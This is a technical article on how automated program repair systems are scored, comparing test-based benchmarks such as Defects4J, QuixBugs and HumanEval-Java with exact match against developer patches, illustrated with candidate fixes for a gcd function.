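# Measuring automated program repair: benchmarks with tests, and the limits of exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU

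## What a repair is and the two ways of scoring it

Automated program repair software takes a faulty program and produces a changed version meant to remove the fault. Programmers spend a lot of time fixing faults by hand. *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier reports that put debugging at more than half the cost of software development.

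Researchers measure a repair system on a benchmark, a fixed collection of faulty programs, and can score its fixes in two ways. Some compare the text of the system's fix with that of the fix programmers wrote, and give a high score if the two look alike. Others run the repaired program and check what it does. A fix can score well by one method and badly by the other, so readers of a repair result need to know which method was used.

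### Bugs, patches and tests

A bug is a mistake in a program's source code that makes the program behave incorrectly. A patch is a change to that code, usually replacing a few lines. The developer patch is the fix written by the project's own programmers, or by the benchmark's creators if a small benchmark program doesn't come from a project. Evaluations use the developer patch as the reference answer.

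A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the outcome with an expected one. The source of the expected outcome is called the test oracle. It is often a value that a programmer typed in, and sometimes the output of a trusted version of the program. A test suite is a collection of tests, and a failing test is often the first sign of a bug.

Zhang and colleagues define the repair task formally. A system receives a faulty program P, a specification S that P does not satisfy, a set O of permitted edits, and a number ε. It must find a program P′ that the edits in O can produce from P, that satisfies S, and that lies within distance ε of P. If ε is 0, no change is possible and the task is only to check whether P already satisfies S. If ε has no limit, the system may write a new program from scratch. Repair lies between these extremes, on the assumption that experienced programmers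 write almost correct programs and that small changes fix most bugs. Ideally S would fully describe what the program should do, but such descriptions are rare, so most systems use the test suite as S.

Repair systems differ in what they are given to work with. *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (Ye, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) ran five systems that each take the source code and a test suite with at least one failing test, and look for changes that make every test pass. *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave ten code language models (neural networks trained on large bodies of source code) no tests, only some or all of the code around a faulty line, with the line itself either missing or turned into a comment. In late 2026, *BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues) described a system that collects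 a method's documentation, the failing tests with their error output, and the nearby code. A language model turns these into a written repair plan and checks the plan against the evidence, and an existing repair system then writes the patch.

In each case the output is a candidate patch, a proposed change not yet judged correct or incorrect. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, some models returned a single line and others the whole function. This affects a text comparison but not a test run, because every line that the system copied unchanged increases the measured similarity.

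### Plausible patches and correct patches

A program is functionally correct if it does what it is required to do on every valid input, however the code is written. For example, a function that takes two non-negative integers, not both zero, and computes their greatest common divisor is functionally correct if it returns the largest number that divides both, for every such pair. Given 21 and 15, it must return 3. Java's `int` type allows about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ valid pairs, which is too many to test them all.

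Researchers therefore use two labels. A plausible patch is a candidate that compiles and passes every test in the benchmark's suite. A correct patch is a plausible patch that also meets the requirement, as judged by people or further checks. Jiang and colleagues had each system produce ten candidates per bug and labelled the first one that passed all the developers' tests as plausible. They then examined that patch by hand and counted it as correct if it was identical to the developer patch or equivalent in behaviour.

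A functionally correct program gives the right result on every valid input, so it passes any valid test suite, meaning one whose inputs are valid and whose expected results follow from the requirement. Passing a suite does not prove that a program is functionally correct, because the suite covers only a tiny part of the valid inputs. Suppose a suite tests five pairs of numbers. A function that kept the five answers in a table and returned 1 for everything else would pass, but it would be wrong on almost every other pair with a common factor. Researchers call a patch that passes the tests but is wrong elsewhere an overfitting patch. They have studied the problem for over a decade, and the studies cited in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) begin in 2015.

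Real test suites are not always valid. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 39 benchmarks and evaluation studies, describes tests that depend on an incidental detail of the reference fix, such as an exact message. A patch that solves the problem another way can fail such a test. A failed test is therefore strong evidence against a patch, though someone may still have to check the test.

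### Comparing texts and running programs

One tradition of scoring treats repair as translation. Faulty code is the source language, fixed code is the target language, and a neural network learns to turn one into the other from examples, much as machine translation learns from pairs of sentences. In the formulation that Zhang and colleagues give, the network receives a faulty snippet X, which is a sequence of tokens (words, names and symbols), and has to find the fixed snippet Y that is most probable given X. It builds Y one token at a time:

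P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, X)

This formula does not involve running the code. Training needs only pairs of texts, and the natural way to score the result is to compare Y with the text that the developers wrote. Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, mined millions of bug fixes from the histories of GitHub projects and trained a network of this kind on them. Hata, Shihab and Neubig (2018), in *Learning to Generate Corrective Patches Using Neural Machine Translation*, trained a similar system, Ratchet, on past fixes and tested it on five open-source projects. They compared its output with the fixes that the developers had adopted and reported F1 scores (a combined measure of how much of the output was correct and how much of the correct answer it contained) between 0.29 and 0.83.

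The other tradition relies on running the program. Ye and colleagues trace it to GenProg, an early repair system for C, and describe its test suites as executable specifications. Some systems generate many patches and keep those that pass the tests. Others run the tests first, extract the conditions a fix would have to meet, and construct a patch that meets them. Both kinds of system already use tests during repair, so scoring them by tests takes no extra machinery. Zhang and colleagues call these scores execution-based and the textual ones match-based.

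The split exists largely because tests take more work to obtain than pairs of faulty and fixed code. Anyone can mine millions of such pairs from commits, the recorded changes in a project's history, whereas tests need a project that builds and someone to supply the expected results. Even for the 40 short programs of the QuixBugs benchmark, Ye and colleagues first had to fix Java programs that did not compile, correct wrong test values and write 35 of the tests by hand.

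Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations of code language models as bug fixers mostly used data from CodeXGLUE, a collection of programming tasks for such models. Its repair data replace real names with placeholders such as VAR1 and include neither the surrounding project nor any tests. The evaluators couldn't run the fixes, so they reported BLEU, a measure of textual similarity borrowed from machine translation. Jiang and colleagues object that many patches with a good BLEU score are wrong.

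They object to the assumption behind all text comparison, that a correct fix looks more like the developer's patch than an incorrect one does. One very small function is enough to cast doubt on this assumption.

### One function and three candidates

The function, gcd, comes from QuixBugs, whose programs each have a bug on a single line. Lin, Koppel and colleagues (*QuixBugs*) took the programs from a contest that gave programmers one minute to find the fix. The function takes two integers, a and b, and its Java body has two lines. The first returns a if b is 0. Otherwise, the second calls gcd again with new arguments: `return gcd(a % b, b);`.

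It should compute the greatest common divisor by Euclid's algorithm. The % operator gives the remainder after division, so 21 % 15 is 6. Since a is a multiple of b plus the remainder, the pairs (a, b) and (b, a % b) have the same common divisors, and the algorithm can replace the first pair with the second. The remainder is always smaller than b, so the second number shrinks at every step until it reaches 0, and the first number is then the answer.

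The bug is in the last line of the function's body, which does not swap the two arguments, so b never changes. The developer patch is `return gcd(b, a % b);`. The faulty line's arithmetic is correct, because for b > 0 the greatest common divisor of a and b equals that of a % b and b. *Loop invariants* (2012), a work on proving loops correct, lists this identity among the function's properties.

Consider three candidate patches:

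- **Candidate A** is the faulty line unchanged: `return gcd(a % b, b);`
- **Candidate B** is `return gcd(a, b);`, which CURE, a neural repair system, produced for this bug in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues.
- **Candidate C** drops the recursion and writes Euclid's algorithm as a loop:

```java
public static int gcd(int a, int b) {
    while (b != 0) {
        int t = b;
        b = a % b;
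        a = t;
    }
    return a;
}
```

For the inputs 21 and 15, the values of a and b develop as follows.

| Step | Developer patch | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21, 15 | 21, 15 | 21, 15 | 21, 15 |
| 2 | 15, 6 | 6, 15 | 21, 15 | 15, 6 |
| 3 | 6, 3 | 6, 15 | 21, 15 | 6, 3 |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 6, 15 | 21, 15 | 3, 0 |
| Result | 3 | never returns | never returns | 3 |

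Candidates A and B give the right answer when b is 0, because the line above the faulty one returns a immediately. For any other b, they keep calling themselves because b never becomes 0. Candidate A can change a only in its first call. After that, a is smaller than b, so taking the remainder again leaves it the same. Candidate B passes on both arguments unchanged. Each call waits for the next and uses a little memory, so in practice the program crashes. Ye and colleagues record this crash, called a stack overflow in Java, on all five of the function's tests, so none of the tests has b equal to 0. *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT* (Sobania, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) shows the Python version ending in a RecursionError on the inputs 4 and 5.

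Candidate C works on every valid input. It replaces (a, b) with (b, a % b) on each pass of its loop, stops on the same condition as the developer patch, and returns the same variable. It therefore goes through the same pairs and returns the same result.

Other repair systems that Jiang and colleagues ran on this function also failed. RewardRepair dropped the word `return`, so its version does not compile. KNOD proposed `gcd(a % b, a)`, which terminates but returns 0 whenever b is not 0. These patches are all small edits of the faulty line, and Jiang and colleagues think the systems rely heavily on that line. Several of the general code language models, which never saw the faulty line, completed the function correctly.

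Candidate C correctly computes greatest common divisors, but it could be called a replacement rather than a repair. The definition of Zhang and colleagues would exclude it under a tight limit ε. Sobania and colleagues applied a similar rule when they tested ChatGPT on QuixBugs in the winter of 2022–23. They did not count a complete re-implementation as a fix, even if it was free of bugs, because the model had not located the fault and had probably reproduced something it had learned. That rule is fair for testing whether a system can locate faults, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting program is correct.

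A correct patch can differ from the developer's without being a complete rewrite. Given the failing input and the error message, ChatGPT fixed `gcd` by checking whether `a`, rather than `b`, is 0 and calling `gcd(b % a, a)`, which also works. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which the code of 45 out of 177 correct patches differed from the developer's, and some of those 45 changed a different part of the program. Lin and colleagues include several corrected versions of each Python program in QuixBugs.

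Candidate A contains the same symbols as the developer patch in a slightly different order, candidate B is the developer patch with a few symbols missing, and candidate C has almost no lines in common with the developer's. Anyone who wants working programs would keep only C, so a useful measure should score C above A and B.

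## Three benchmarks with runnable tests: QuixBugs, Defects4J and HumanEval-Java

To score a patch by running it, researchers need a faulty program that compiles, tests that fail because of the fault, and a fixed version that passes those tests. Java repair research relies heavily on three collections that supply these. Defects4J (2014) has bugs from real projects, QuixBugs (2017) has short algorithms with one-line mistakes, and HumanEval-Java (2023) has programming exercises into which researchers inserted bugs. The same repair system can get very different scores on the three.

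### Defects4J: bugs from real projects

Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) built *Defects4J* for research on software testing. Testing researchers want to know whether a method catches the mistakes that programmers really make. Open-source projects document many such mistakes, but extracting one from a project's history and making it run again takes a lot of work. Most researchers therefore planted faults by hand or used mutants, copies of a program in which a tool has made a small change such as replacing + with −. An older public repository of faulty programs had only 35 real Java bugs, none with tests.

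The first release of Defects4J had 357 bugs from five programs: the charting library JFreeChart, Google's Closure compiler, the date library Joda-Time, and the general-purpose libraries Commons Math and Commons Lang. The latest versions of the five programs at the time together had about 321,000 lines of code and 20,109 tests.

Each item has a faulty and a fixed version of a whole program, which differ only by the bug fix. A script finds candidates by searching a project's history for commits that change source code and link to an entry in the project's bug tracker. It runs the project's tests on the fixed version and discards every test that fails, because a correct patch would fail it too. Most of the versions came with such tests. The script then runs the remaining tests on the faulty version and keeps the bug if it causes at least one test to fail. Finally, a person compares the two versions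 and removes any change unrelated to the bug, such as a new feature.

Just and colleagues produce each faulty version in Defects4J by taking the fixed version and undoing only the fix. The faulty program may therefore never have existed in the project's history, but the developer patch contains only the repair.

Some of these patches are tiny. In bug 20 of JFreeChart, which Jiang and colleagues use as an example, a constructor passes the wrong colour and line style for a marker's outline. The developers fixed it by changing `super(paint, stroke, paint, stroke, alpha);` to `super(paint, stroke, outlinePaint, outlineStroke, alpha);`.

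Other bugs need new code. Su and colleagues describe one in Commons CLI, a library that reads command-line options. Some options belong to a group from which the user may choose only one. In the failing test, the command line selects option a, and a separate list of settings supplies option b from the same group. The program should keep a and ignore b, but it tries to select both and stops with an error. The repair has to add a missing check.

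The projects use different build tools, and the Apache Commons libraries even switched from one tool to another and back within ten years. Defects4J hides these differences behind a few commands. To obtain the faulty version of JFreeChart bug 20 and test it, a researcher types:

```
defects4j checkout -p Chart -v 20b -w /tmp/chart_20
cd /tmp/chart_20
defects4j compile
defects4j test
```

The letter b after the bug number stands for the buggy version, and f would fetch the fixed one. To judge a candidate patch, the researcher edits the file in that folder and repeats the last two commands. If the program compiles and no test fails, the patch is plausible. The command `defects4j export -p tests.trigger` lists the tests that expose the bug.

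The projects' own developers wrote the tests, so the number of tests varies widely between projects. Ouyang, Yang and Zhang (2024) counted 54 in one version of Commons CSV, which has about 800 lines of code, and 15,393 in one version of Commons Collections. According to the Defects4J documentation, some tests fail unexpectedly unless the computer is set to Los Angeles time, and a different version of Java can have the same effect, which would make a correct patch look wrong.

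Defects4J currently accepts a bug only if someone reported it, a single commit fixed it by changing source code, and a test consistently fails before the fix and passes after it. It therefore leaves out mistakes in configuration files, repairs that took several commits, intermittent bugs, and bugs for which nobody wrote a test. It also leaves out projects without a working test suite. Durieux and Martinez (2019), in *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, point out that nobody knows how real-world bugs are distributed, so nobody can tell how representative any such collection is.

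Requiring an exposing test also makes the task somewhat easier than real repair. The test comes with the fixed version, and Just and colleagues note that some of the projects considered it good practice to commit a test with the fix. A repair system that takes tests as input may therefore receive one that didn't exist when the user reported the problem.

### Which Defects4J bugs a score covers

Papers give different bug counts for Defects4J because its maintainers have added some bugs and withdrawn others. They call withdrawn bugs deprecated, and bugs that can still be reproduced active. They usually withdraw a bug because a newer version of Java behaves differently. They never renumber the remaining bugs, since papers refer to them by number.

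| Release | Active bugs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First release (2014) | 357 | Five projects |
| 1.2 | 395 | 38 bugs from Mockito, a testing library |
| Interim release | 438 | 43 more bugs from the Closure compiler |
| 2.0 | 835 | 426 bugs from eleven new projects, 29 bugs retired |
| 3.0.1 | 854 | 24 retired bugs restored, 5 others retired |

Version 2.0 of Defects4J has 835 active bugs, of which 444 are new and 391 come from the original 395. The other four originals are among the 29 bugs retired in that version. Jiang and colleagues give the size of version 1.2 as 393 and do not say why. They probably left out the two retired Closure bugs, numbers 63 and 93.

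Researchers use the label "Defects4J v2.0" for the 444 additional bugs, not all 835 in the release. They report these separately from the older bugs because repair systems had competed on version 1.2 for years, and designers may have adapted their systems to it. Ouyang and colleagues ran twelve systems on both groups and found signs of this adaptation among the traditional systems and those that treat repair as translation. The one system in their study that used a large language model was less affected.

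Durieux and Martinez had already found a similar pattern across benchmarks. Of the 24 Java repair tools they surveyed, 22 had been tried on Defects4J. They ran eleven of the tools on 2,141 bugs from five benchmarks. At least one tool found a patch that passed the tests for 47% of the Defects4J bugs, compared with 10–30% of the bugs in the other benchmarks.

Most papers also use only part of the collection. A hunk is an unbroken run of changed lines, and a single-hunk bug is one whose developer patch has only one hunk. Jiang and colleagues count 130 single-hunk bugs among the 393 in version 1.2 and 108 among the 444 added later, or 28% of the total. They used only these 238 because the best neural repair systems could handle no others. This excludes every bug that needs coordinated changes in several places.

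Other researchers have tested on different numbers of Defects4J bugs. Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, ran the first repair experiment on Defects4J and used 224 of the 357 bugs then available. They left out the Closure compiler because its tests did not follow the conventions of JUnit, the standard testing framework for Java. Ouyang and colleagues kept the 140 bugs that a change to a single line can fix. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, used the 525 bugs that lie within a single function. In late 2026, Su and colleagues ran their system on all 835. Fixing 40 bugs would mean fixing 29% of Ouyang and colleagues' subset but 5% of the bugs in Su and colleagues' experiment.

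### QuixBugs: short algorithms with one wrong line

Lin and colleagues wanted a benchmark in more than one programming language. Repair tools and benchmarks at the time each covered a single language, which made it hard to compare a tool for Python with one for Java. The team found programs in the Quixey Challenge, the one-minute contest mentioned above. Quixey, a start-up that made a search engine for mobile apps, ran it from 2011 to 2013 and paid $100 for a successful fix. The people who wrote the puzzles knew nothing about repair software, so they couldn't have chosen bugs to suit a particular tool.

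QuixBugs contains 40 programs that implement well-known algorithms for tasks such as sorting a list, searching a graph or solving the Towers of Hanoi. Each program exists in Python and Java and comes with test inputs and expected results. Lin and colleagues translated the Python programs into Java by hand, keeping each bug on a single line. The translation was sometimes awkward, for example because a Python list can mix data types in a way that is unnatural in Java. Some of the original programs relied on libraries that did not exist, so the translators had to write them.

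Lin and colleagues sorted the bugs into 14 classes. The largest is swapped variables, with six programs including `gcd`. Five programs use the wrong variable, five use the wrong comparison (such as > instead of ≥), four have off-by-one errors, and four are missing a whole line.

Ye and colleagues found that the 40 QuixBugs programs range from 9 to 67 lines each in Java and total 1,034 lines. By comparison, the Closure compiler has about 90,000. The programs can still be complex, since 14 are recursive and 13 contain nested loops.

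The first release of QuixBugs could not score patches automatically, because its test driver printed the expected and actual results side by side for a person to compare. Ye and colleagues replaced the driver with 259 JUnit tests (between 3 and 14 per program) that report success or failure themselves. They also wrote a correct Java version of every program, based on the corrected Python version.

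On the faulty programs, 189 of the 259 tests fail and 70 pass. In 15 programs, including `gcd`, every test fails, whereas in most benchmarks the faulty program passes at least some tests. Repair systems use passing tests to identify behavior they must not break, and some systems, such as Nopol, can't work properly without them. Nopol repairs faulty conditions by collecting values from test runs and searching for an expression that fits them.

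Some bugs also make the program run forever, so the tests need a time limit, which Ye and colleagues set at 60 seconds. The QuixBugs documentation lists two Python tests that are slow even on correct code. One takes about four minutes and runs only on request, and the other never runs. A Python patch that "passes all tests" has therefore normally not been run on either of them.

A researcher can test the faulty Python version of `gcd` with `pytest python_testcases/test_gcd.py` and the corrected version by adding `--correct`. Candidates A and B fail all five Java tests, while candidate C and the developer patch pass them all, so the tests rank the three candidates correctly.

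QuixBugs leaves out everything that surrounds a function in a real project, including other files to consult and unfamiliar names. The function's name may even be enough of a hint for a model to repair it. Jiang and colleagues think that language models could repair `gcd` without seeing the faulty line because they had learned from other text what the letters stand for.

### HumanEval-Java: exercises with inserted bugs

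Jiang and colleagues built HumanEval-Java to test language models on bugs absent from their training data. They started from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that test whether models can write code. They translated the solutions into Java and the tests into JUnit, then inserted a bug into each solution, so every faulty function comes with a correct version and tests. All of the bugs are single-hunk, but some involve only a wrong operator while others require changes to several lines.

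One of the functions, `sort_numbers`, takes a string of number words and sorts them by value. The correct version looks up the value of each word before comparing. The faulty version calls `Collections.sort(number_array);`, which sorts the words alphabetically. Given "three one five", it returns "five one three" when it should return "one three five". Another function should return the second-smallest number in a list. Its faulty version stores the numbers in a structure that keeps duplicates, so if the smallest number is 1 and it appears twice, the function returns 1.

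The advantage of inserted bugs is that nobody can have published a fix for them before the benchmark appears. But they are guesses about what programmers get wrong, added to correct functions rather than reported by users. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the programs are small, and they call for a benchmark of larger programs that models have not seen.

### The 2023 comparison of language models and repair systems

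Jiang and colleagues used all three benchmarks to test whether general code language models could compete with systems designed for repair. Their 442 bugs comprised the single-hunk bugs in Defects4J, the 40 in QuixBugs and the 164 in HumanEval-Java. They compared ten models from four families (PLBART, CodeT5, CodeGen and InCoder), ranging from 60 million to 6 billion parameters, with four neural repair systems (CURE, RewardRepair, Recoder and KNOD). Some of the same researchers had developed CURE and KNOD, so they had no obvious reason to favour the language models.

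The researchers told every system where the bug was. Their limit of ten candidates per bug comes from a survey in which 93% of developers said they would review no more than ten patches. Earlier repair systems often generated hundreds or thousands of candidates per bug, which makes it much more likely that one will pass.

The table shows the number of bugs correctly fixed by the best repair system, KNOD, and by the best language model, the larger version of InCoder.

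| Benchmark | Bugs | KNOD | InCoder, as released | InCoder, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J 1.2, single-hunk | 130 | 20 | 16 | 41 |
| Bugs added in Defects4J 2.0, single-hunk | 108 | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| HumanEval-Java | 164 | 18 | 59 | 70 |
| All | 442 | 61 | 105 | 161 |

Without any training in repair, InCoder fixed 105 bugs, 72% more than KNOD. Almost all of this lead comes from HumanEval-Java. InCoder fixed 46 of the other 278 bugs and KNOD fixed 43, so a study without HumanEval-Java would have found them nearly equal. On version 1.2 of Defects4J, the repair systems were ahead. Recoder, which came third among them overall, fixed 24 bugs there.

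Two bugs help to explain the difference. In bug 75 of Commons Math, a method that should return a percentage calls the function for cumulative percentages, and the fix is to change one name. The repair systems, which edit the faulty line, fixed the bug. All ten language models failed, even when the prompt included the faulty line, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the lack of surrounding code. In contrast, the models from three of the four families inferred from the rest of `sort_numbers` that it had to sort by value, while CURE and Recoder returned the faulty line unchanged.

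Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the ten models, training them further on 129,300 pairs of faulty and fixed code from GitHub. All ten models improved, and all of them now beat KNOD. InCoder reached 161 fixes, and the middle-sized CodeT5 model went from 9 to 116. However, the models had learned to focus on the faulty line, sometimes too much, and the three families that had repaired `sort_numbers` now got it wrong.

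These figures are now dated. The largest model in the study had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI's Codex fixed 173 of the bugs without fine-tuning, but Jiang and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because they could not fine-tune it or rule out that it had seen the benchmarks. In late 2026 Su and colleagues reported 256 correct repairs on the full set of 835 Defects4J bugs with one combination of repair system and model. Jiang and colleagues' study is still useful for its method and for showing that a total over several benchmarks can hide opposite results.

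### What runnable tests add to pairs of texts

The three benchmarks have little in common apart from being runnable.

| | Defects4J | QuixBugs | HumanEval-Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the bugs | Developers' own mistakes, from project histories | Puzzles from a contest for programmers | Inserted by researchers into correct solutions |
| Size | 854 active bugs in 17 projects (version 3.0.1) | 40 programs of 9 to 67 lines, in Java and Python | 164 Java functions |
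| Tests per bug | The project's own tests, from dozens to thousands, with at least one that exposes the bug | 3 to 14 in Java | The original problem's tests, translated into JUnit |
| Kind of fix | From one line to changes in several places | One line | One run of adjacent lines |

With only text pairs, an evaluator can't tell whether a patch that differs from the developer's, such as candidate C for `gcd`, is correct. Running the tests exposes many incorrect patches.

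With runnable programs, researchers can also see how a patch fails. Jiang and colleagues found that an average of 73% of candidate patches compiled for the CodeGen models, and between 44% and 62% for the repair systems. A patch that uses a nonexistent variable can look almost identical to the correct one. In the JFreeChart example, a system has to discover that the variables `outlinePaint` and `outlineStroke` are available at that point in the program, and the compiler checks that the names it uses exist.

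Both the repair system and the evaluator can use the tests. Many systems rank the program's statements by how suspicious they are, based on which statements the passing and failing tests execute. They change the most suspicious statements first and run the whole test suite after each change. Because the fixed version of the program also runs, researchers can generate new inputs and compare a patch's output with the fixed version's. Ye and colleagues did this to find patches that had passed only because the original tests were weak.

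Evaluating repair systems with tests takes computing time. Martinez and colleagues ran three systems on 224 bugs, stopping each attempt at the first patch or after three hours, and needed 17.6 days of computation. Ouyang and colleagues had more than 1.8 million candidate patches to analyse and used a special tool to reduce the computing time for testing.

The benchmarks also contain few bugs. Jiang and colleagues could test their systems on 442 bugs, but they had 143,666 pairs of faulty and fixed code to divide between training and tuning. Those pairs had no tests, so the only way to score a system on them was to compare its output with the developer patch.

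## Exact match with the developer patch

When a bug fix comes without tests, the simplest way to score a candidate patch is to check whether it is identical to the developer patch. Each candidate scores 1 if it is identical and 0 otherwise. Researchers call the share of identical candidates exact match, though some papers call it accuracy or perfect prediction.

### What counts as identical

Evaluators differ in how strictly they define an exact match. If they compare raw characters, a single extra space makes a candidate fail. Usually they remove whitespace and comments first, or compare the patches token by token, which has much the same effect. Under a looser rule, two patches match if their syntax trees are the same. A parser builds such a tree from source code, with constructs like calls and loops as nodes and names and symbols as leaves.

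The developer patch for `gcd` is `return gcd(b, a % b);`. The table applies the three rules to some other ways of writing that line and to the three candidates from the first section.

| Candidate | Same characters | Same tokens | Same syntax tree | Computes the gcd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return gcd(b,a%b);` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `return gcd(b, (a % b));` | no | no | yes | yes |
| `return gcd(b, a - b * (a / b));` | no | no | no | yes |
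| Candidate A, the faulty line unchanged | no | no | no | no |
| Candidate B, `return gcd(a, b);` | no | no | no | no |
| Candidate C, the loop | no | no | no | yes |

The extra parentheses in the second line disappear in the tree because its shape already records the grouping. Some parsers keep them as a node, and then this candidate fails too. The third line calculates the remainder by hand. Integer division in Java drops the fraction, so `a - b * (a / b)` always equals `a % b`, but comparing text or trees does not show this.

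Candidates A, B and C all score 0 under every rule, so exact match doesn't distinguish the working program from the two broken ones. Candidate A scores 0 even though it contains the same ten tokens as the developer patch, in a different order.

The choice between exact match and syntax-tree match seems to matter little in practice. Cai and Jiang (2025), in *Adapting Knowledge Prompt Tuning for Enhanced Automated Program Repair*, scored the same patches both ways. On 122 Python bugs, their best model scored 18.03% by exact match and 18.85% by syntax tree, a difference of one patch. Syntax-tree match allows differences in notation, but a different solution still scores 0.

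### Accuracy at k

Repair systems often propose several candidates for a bug, in order of preference. Accuracy at k counts a bug as fixed if any of the first k candidates matches:

accuracy at k = (number of bugs with at least one exact match among the first k candidates) / (number of bugs)

With k = 1, accuracy at k is plain exact match. Suppose a system's list for `gcd` is A, B, C and then the developer patch. Accuracy at 1, 2 and 3 is 0, and accuracy at 4 is 1, although C already works.

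For a fixed list, the score never falls as k grows, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same k. A high score at a large k means that the right text was often somewhere in the list, but a programmer who doesn't have the developer patch must still find it.

### The mined Java fixes

Exact match became a standard measure of repair largely through the dataset of Tufano and colleagues. They searched public GitHub activity from March 2011 to October 2017 for commits whose messages contained "fix" or "solve" together with "bug", "issue", "problem" or "error", and found about ten million. Two of the researchers read a sample of 384 and judged 97.6% of them to be real bug fixes. The team then kept only changes to existing Java files and dropped commits that changed more than five such files, which left 787,178 commits.

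A commit can change several methods (Java functions). Tufano and colleagues made a separate pair of faulty and fixed code from each changed method, which gave them about 2.3 million pairs. They treated each pair as an independent bug fix, even when several came from the same commit.

Programmers use far more names than the network could learn, so a tool replaced them with numbered placeholders. The first variable in a method became `VAR_1`, the first method name `METHOD_1`, and the first piece of quoted text `STRING_1`. The faulty line of `gcd` would become something like `return METHOD_1(VAR_1 % VAR_2, VAR_2);`. The researchers kept 272 very common words and values, such as `size` and `0`. The placeholders cut the vocabulary to about 430 tokens. Cai and Jiang got their lowest scores, at most 2.56%, on a sample of this dataset, and they suspect that the missing names made it hard for the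 models to work out what the code was for.

Finally, Tufano and colleagues removed pairs that a parser could not read, pairs whose two versions were identical after the renaming, and pairs with very large changes. They kept 58,350 pairs of small methods (up to 50 tokens) and 65,455 pairs of medium ones (51 to 100 tokens). They trained on 80% of each group, tuned on 10% and tested on 10%.

Tufano and colleagues had no tests to check what the output does. They did not try to compile it, because that required downloading and building thousands of projects. They counted a bug as fixed if one of the network's candidates was identical to the developers' method after the renaming.

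| Candidates per bug | Small methods (5,835 test bugs) | Medium methods (6,545 test bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.22% | 3.22% |
| 10 | 36.31% | 17.82% |
| 50 | 50.16% | 28.55% |

The same network fixes between 9% and 50% of the small methods, depending on k. Few developers would review more than ten patches, so the middle row is the most realistic.

In 2021 the dataset became the code repair task of CodeXGLUE, a collection of programming tasks. In *CodeXGLUE*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) reported three scores for each repair model and ranked the models by exact match, averaged over the small and medium methods. Their best model, built on a network called CodeBERT, exactly matched the developer's patch for 16.4% of the small methods and 5.2% of the medium ones, an average of 10.8%.

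In *Improving Automated Program Repair with Domain Adaptation*, Zirak and Hemmati (2022) later used this task and its measure to test whether repair models work on unfamiliar projects. The CodeXGLUE model's exact match on small methods fell by 26% when the test bugs came from projects not in its training data.

### Why a mismatch proves little

Exact match can count a correct patch as wrong, because many different programs behave in the same way, as the working versions of `gcd` do. The developer patch is just one of these programs. The developers chose it partly out of habit and partly to suit the surrounding code, but others would also have met the requirement.

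Both premises are hard to dispute, but they don't show how often correct patches differ from the developer's. If repair systems nearly always reproduced the developer's patch when they fixed a bug correctly, other correct patches would hardly affect the score.

The figure of 45 out of 177 mentioned earlier comes from Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019), *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* They collected 185 patches that ten repair tools had produced for Defects4J bugs and the tools' makers had judged correct. An earlier study had checked 11 of these and rejected two. Twenty-seven third-year students examined the other 174, three students to a patch, and the researchers removed six more as a result. Of the remaining 177 patches, 132 were the same as the developer patch and 45 (25.4%) were not.

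In 33 of the 45, the tool edited the same place in a different way. For one bug in the Closure compiler, the developers deleted an `if` statement. A tool called SimFix kept the statement but gave it a condition that can never be true at that point, so its body never runs.

Ten patches made a different edit in a different place. In a JFreeChart bug, the program copies a series of data points but keeps an outdated minimum and maximum. The developers reset the two values in the method that makes the copy. SimFix's patch recalculates them when the program adds a point, in another method 430 lines away.

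The last two patches made the developers' own edit in a slightly different place. In a Commons Math method that adds two numbers, a tool called CapGen inserted the right check for invalid numbers, but put it before a line that rejects a missing argument instead of after it. Wang and colleagues consider the order irrelevant, but it matters in the rare case where the first number is invalid and the second is missing. CapGen's version then returns a result, while the developers' version reports an error.

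The true share of correct patches that differ from the developer patch could be higher than a quarter. The students judged whether each patch was equivalent to the developer patch, and people recognise equivalence more easily when two patches look alike. The tools also date from 2019 or earlier, and most made small edits to existing code. A language model that rewrites a whole function can write many more correct patches that differ from the developer's.

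A mismatch is still some evidence that a patch is wrong. Suppose a system produces 100 patches, of which 40 are correct, and 30 of those 40 match the developer patch, about the proportion Wang and colleagues found. Of the 70 patches that don't match, 10 are correct, so a mismatch lowers the chance that a patch is correct from 40% to 14%. But counting every mismatch as a failure would reject a quarter of the correct patches.

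### What a match is worth

A match is much more informative than a mismatch. Two programs with the same text behave the same, so a matching patch is correct whenever the developer patch is. In Defects4J, the developers' version has passed the project's tests, so a matching patch passes them too.

Fixes mined from commits offer no such assurance, and Tufano and colleagues give examples from their results. In one, a method sets a variable to null (no value) and then reads its length, which causes an error. The developers added a check that returns 0 if the variable is null, so the method no longer crashes but can only return 0. In another, the developers moved code into the default branch of a `switch` statement, which made the method easier to read without changing what it does. The network reproduced both changes exactly and got full credit for each. A model trained on the developers' fix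 can also match it by memorization.

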